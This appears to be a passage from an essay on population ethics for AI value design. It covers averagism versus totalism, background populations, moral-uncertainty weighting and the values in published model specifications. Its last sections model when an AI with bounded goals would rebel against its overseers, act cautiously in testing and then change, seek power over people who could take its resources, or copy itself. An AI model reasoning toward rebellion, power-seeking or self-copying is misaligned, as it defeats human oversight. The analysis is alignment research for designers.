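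Participants who approved of adding suffering people may therefore have averaged over only the people in the question, or they may have assumed that those people were everyone who had ever existed. Their answers fit both possibilities, but an AI would behave very differently depending on which it learned. If it averaged over only the people in each question, it would never count a large background population, so its averagism would not converge with any other view.

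Earlier studies have similar ambiguities. The economist Dean Spears asked participants to choose between smaller populations with higher average incomes and larger ones with lower average incomes. Participants valued both size and income, but their responses varied with the details of the question. In another study, 46 per cent of participants ranked a larger population with excellent lives above one of ten billion people with equally good lives. A totalist would always prefer the larger population, while an averagist who didn't consider a background population would be indifferent.

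Caviola and colleagues also discuss a 2015 study by Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, in which the vast majority of participants preferred one person at happiness level 5 to fifteen people at level 1. This preference fits averagism, but it also fits totalism if participants considered lives at level 1 worse than nothing. They may have, since the scale described that level as "very sad". An AI that misplaced zero on such a scale would learn the wrong critical level.

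Tests of language models raise the same question about who counts. *Utility Engineering* fitted a logarithmic curve to only the lives mentioned in the test question, so going from 10 lives to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If the logarithm applied to everyone in existence instead, and there were a million bystanders, the second step would be worth about ten times as much as the first, as it would be if every life added the same value. A questionnaire could test whether a model's valuation depends on how many other beings exist by stating that number and varying it.

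A designer must also decide which human judgements the AI should learn. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 US adults a version of the trolley problem in which diverting a runaway mine train would save four miners and kill one. Each participant judged one of four cases.

| What participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | It should happen |
|---|---|---|
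| A human repairman's action | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot's action | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The action of a robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers' decision to program the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot much alike, but they were more reluctant to approve of the sacrifice when the question mentioned the engineers. Some of the differences are only borderline significant, and the experiment used one dilemma with a fixed number of people. If the effect extends to population ethics, people might give one answer when asked which of two worlds is better and another when asked what a company should program an AI to bring about. A designer would need the first answer to learn an axiology and the second to learn what people would permit an AI to do.

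### An additive stand-in

A designer who finds averagism plausible might still give the AI a critical-level view, with the level fixed at the best current estimate of the background population's average welfare. The AI would not need to study distant populations, and nobody could change its choices by feeding it false evidence about them. If the designer were a totalist or a prioritarian, an additive specification would be correct, and mistakes about the background population would not matter.

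For an averagist designer, the loss from an error in the AI's fixed welfare level grows with the number of lives the AI can create, because the AI misjudges each new life by the size of the error. Suppose the AI must choose between raising ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 and creating a trillion people at 1.5, and the background population is very large, with an average welfare of either 0 or 1.6. The table gives the loss by averagist standards, in units of ten billion.

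| Level given to the AI | What it does | Loss if the true average is 0 | Loss if the true average is 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Creates the trillion | 0 | 11 |
| 1.6 | Raises the ten billion | 149 | 0 |

The loss from setting the level too high is over thirteen times the loss from setting it too low, so in this case the designer should choose the low level unless they are more than 93 per cent confident that the average is 1.6. This asymmetry depends on the particular numbers. If the possible averages were 0 and 3, the two losses would be 149 and 151.

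An egalitarian designer would also have to decide how much priority the AI gives to the badly off. If the designer used the penalty based on average welfare gaps and wrongly assumed that everyone in the background population had a welfare of 0, the AI would give no extra weight to the worse off among people with lives worth living.

Errors about the background's size also matter, because an additive stand-in approximates averagism poorly when the AI can create many more lives than the background contains. Suppose there are 10¹³ bystanders with welfare 0, and the AI can either raise the ten billion people's welfare for certain or take a 1 in 10,000 chance of creating 10¹⁵ people with welfare 1.5. On totalism, the stand-in here, creating those people would be 150,000 times as good as helping, so the gamble is worth 15 times as much as the certain gain. On averagism, creating them would be about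 1,500 times as good, so the gamble is worth less than a sixth of the certain gain. A designer could reduce this risk by using the stand-in only for choices that affect far fewer lives than have already been lived.

### Letting evidence set the critical level

If the AI keeps an averagist rule, it can correct its critical level as it learns more about the background population. This only helps with later choices, since the AI cannot undo, for example, the creation of a trillion people. Until it makes the correction, a wrong estimate does just as much harm as it would if the level were fixed.

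An averagist AI would also have a strong reason to investigate distant populations. Suppose that, in the same choice, it gives equal probability to a background average of 0 and one of 1.6. If it acts at once, it creates the trillion people, for an expected value of ½ × 150 + ½ × (−10) = 70. If it first finds out the true average, it can create them if the average is 0 and help the existing people if it is 1.6, for an expected value of ½ × 150 + ½ × 1 = 75.5. The information is worth 5.5 units, or five and a half times as much as raising the welfare of everyone alive from 1 to 2. The AI would therefore give up a great deal of present welfare for reliable evidence about beings it could never affect, whereas an AI with additive values would give up none unless the evidence had some other use.

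This is the Egyptology objection applied to an AI's research spending. A designer who shares the AI's averagist values may think the money well spent, because the information would make later decisions better by averagist standards. But anyone able to fake the evidence would have more reason to target the AI, and the AI would need a rule for risk that kept very small possible worlds from dominating its decisions.

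The designer could have human institutions, rather than the AI, set the estimate and revise it when the evidence warranted. This would work much like a stand-in with an adjustable level. It would limit how far a single piece of evidence could move the AI, but the AI would keep acting on a mistaken estimate until people noticed and replaced it.

### Weighing several views at once

A designer who cannot decide between theories could have the AI give some weight to each. The most familiar rule assigns each theory a credence (the probability that it is correct) and maximises expected moral value. The book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) discusses this rule at length, along with methods for theories whose values cannot be placed on one scale.

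In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017), Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argue that as the number of lives at stake grows, this rule increasingly recommends the option that is best according to additive views, such as totalism or a critical-level view, even if the agent has little credence in them. This is because total welfare can grow without limit, while average welfare can never exceed that of the best-off person.

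For example, suppose that an AI has 99 per cent credence in averagism and 1 per cent in totalism, that the whole population is ten billion people at welfare 1, and that raising them all to 2 is worth one unit on both theories. Creating n people at 1.5 is worth less than half a unit on averagism, however large n is, but 1.5n/10¹⁰ units on totalism. Once n exceeds about 350 billion, the AI creates the new people rather than helping the existing ones, although it is almost certain that helping the existing ones is better.

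This result depends on the assumption that helping the ten billion has the same value under each theory. Each theory determines only the relative sizes of its own differences in value. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a thousand leaves its recommendations unchanged but gives it a thousand times as much influence in the mixture.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the choice of scale can matter. They compare three utilitarian views: one with no bounds on value, one with both an upper and a lower bound, and one with only an upper bound. On every view, they set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on the two bounded views but only 0.0001 on the unbounded one. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the unbounded view and the view with both bounds, but −10,000 on the view with only an upper bound.

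The AI can choose between a safety-focused option and an upside-focused option. The first gives a 5 per cent chance of the best future, a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The second gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. With equal credence in the three views, the expected values are as follows. The values can be compared only within a row.

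| Scale on which the views agree | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Worst future to the best future | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

The pairwise method uses what two views have in common to put them on the same scale. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper bound both add up bad things, so the method sets the worst future at −10,000 on both. This multiplies every value on the unbounded view by 10,000. The two bounded views count good things in the same way, so they stay on the same scale as each other. The unbounded view then dominates the mixture. On the first scale, the view with only an upper bound dominates instead, because the worst future has such a low value on that view.

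Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three scales because they depend on how much of the universe we can affect. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that this region was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If a scale equated the best feasible futures on all views, that discovery would have cut the unbounded view's influence over familiar choices to less than a billionth of what it had been. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible to equalise the variance of each view's values across a fixed range of outcomes. In their example, this puts the safety-focused option only slightly ahead.

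Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation and other approaches that avoid comparing values between theories can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory the agent finds credible. This is a reason to look for real comparisons. Tarsney argues that such comparisons are often possible between theories that share enough principles, even if not all moral theories can be compared.

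Totalism and averagism agree that, within a fixed population, a unit of welfare has the same value whoever receives it. A designer could use this to put the two theories on a common scale, by stipulating that both give the same value to one extra unit for someone alive now. But the designer would also have to say whether this holds in the actual universe or in one without bystanders, and the AI's choices can depend on which they pick.

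Suppose they agree in the actual universe and the background is very large. Averagism then acts like a critical-level view whose level is c. The mixture is also a critical-level view, and its level is c multiplied by the credence in averagism. If c is 1.6 and the AI gives each theory half its credence, the level is 0.8, so the AI creates the trillion people at 1.5. It would help the existing people instead only if its credence in averagism were above 93 per cent. When the credences are equal, hedging also halves the misjudgement of each life caused by an error in estimating c, because the mixture's level shifts by only half the error.

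Suppose instead that the scale is set so that the theories agree in a universe containing only the ten billion. Each bystander then reduces averagism's influence by reducing the effect of any choice on the average. Consider again the AI with 99 per cent credence in averagism, which can now either help the ten billion or create a hundred billion people at 1.5. If it thinks nobody else exists, it helps. If it thinks there are also 10¹³ bystanders at 1.6, it creates the new people, although by averagist standards this is now worse than doing nothing. On this scale, an error about the number of bystanders can make the AI follow a theory in which it has almost no confidence.

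Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a counterargument. If the theories could bargain before knowing what the universe was like, an unbounded theory would give up influence in our universe to have most of its influence in universes where agents could create far more value. An AI that followed this reasoning might let averagism decide most of its actual choices, but this assumes that theories can trade influence between universes that may not exist.

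### Specifying no axiology

The companies that build the leading AI systems do not describe the values they want as averagist, egalitarian, prioritarian or totalist. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions do not cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version lists five values, none of which is a rule for ranking populations: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

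Harm minimisation comes closest. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. This does not determine whether failing to create a happy life is a harm. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

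*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. The model may point out consequences people have overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. If people asked a model to plan the settlement of other galaxies, it should explain that the best plan might depend on whether one cares about total or average welfare, and leave the choice to them.

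Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes a different approach with a similar result for population ethics. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It defines good values as genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". Anthropic says that the document is the final authority on its vision for Claude and directly shapes the models' behaviour, but that their behaviour may not always match its ideals.

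*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which Anthropic puts ethical practice ahead of theorising. Anthropic hopes that Claude, like a human being, can act ethically without first resolving difficult philosophical questions. It also wants Claude to make good decisions under conditions that include moral uncertainty and disagreement. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks that the October revision widened the difference.

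People often act well without an axiology, but they rely heavily on shared intuitions to do so, as Shulman and colleagues argued when discussing machines with explicit theories. Those intuitions developed in cases where few choices affected how many beings would ever exist. Eckersley's argument also implies that leaving the axiology out of a document does not keep it out of the model. The designer might not know whether the model's implicit ranking depends on a background population, which makes it hard to estimate in advance how much harm an error about that population would do.

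Human control limits that harm. If the AI only advises, its mistakes about distant populations do harm only when people act on its advice, and they can ask how the advice would change if the background population were different. Human control protects less when nobody recognises that a decision affects population. For example, an AI that plans farms or reservoirs may greatly change the number of wild animals as a side effect. Mowshowitz notes that under the new Model Spec, users may now override the principle about controlling and communicating side effects.

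### Goals that are easily satisfied

A designer might also try to limit the damage from mistaken values by giving an AI easily satisfied goals. A modest amount of resources would give such an AI most of what it could want, so it would prefer a guaranteed share to a risky attempt to take much more. The designer could combine this approach with any of the other options.

A ceiling on the value of the whole universe would not reliably have this effect, because it makes little difference when there is enough value elsewhere. Suppose that the AI values the total amount of some good in the universe, T, at T / (T + 1). It can accept people's offer of one unit for certain, or rebel, with a 10 per cent chance of getting a trillion units and a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing. If there is none of the good elsewhere, the offer is worth 0.5 and rebellion about 0.1, so the AI accepts. If there are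 more than about eight units elsewhere, it rebels. With 10¹⁵ units elsewhere, its expected gain from rebelling is about a hundred billion times its gain from accepting.

An error about the background would therefore be very harmful. The AI might behave cautiously throughout testing because it believed the universe was nearly empty, and then become willing to gamble after reading astronomical evidence that it was not. If the ceiling applied only to the resources the AI itself held, it would accept the guaranteed unit whatever it learned about the rest of the universe.

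A local ceiling makes the AI indifferent to opportunities that its designers might consider very valuable, so it suits an AI that works for others in return for an allotment better than one that decides humanity's future. The ceiling must also be low. If the AI values its own holdings r at r / (r + 10¹²), the trillion units are worth half the maximum and one unit is worth almost nothing, so the AI would rebel.

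Even a satisfied AI may want more security. Suppose it values r units of resources at r / (r + 1) and already has 999 units, which gives it 0.999 of the maximum value. Unlimited extra resources would add only 0.001, but removing a 1 per cent risk of losing everything would add about 0.01, ten times as much. The AI might therefore try to gain power over the people who could take its resources away. To prevent this, the designers would have to make those resources very secure, or give the AI goals that its shutdown would not frustrate.

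The designers would also have to decide what counts as local when an AI can copy itself. If each copy has its own ceiling and the original values satisfying every copy, making a million copies raises the maximum a millionfold. To prevent this, the ceiling would have to cover the combined holdings of all the copies, including any the AI might make later.
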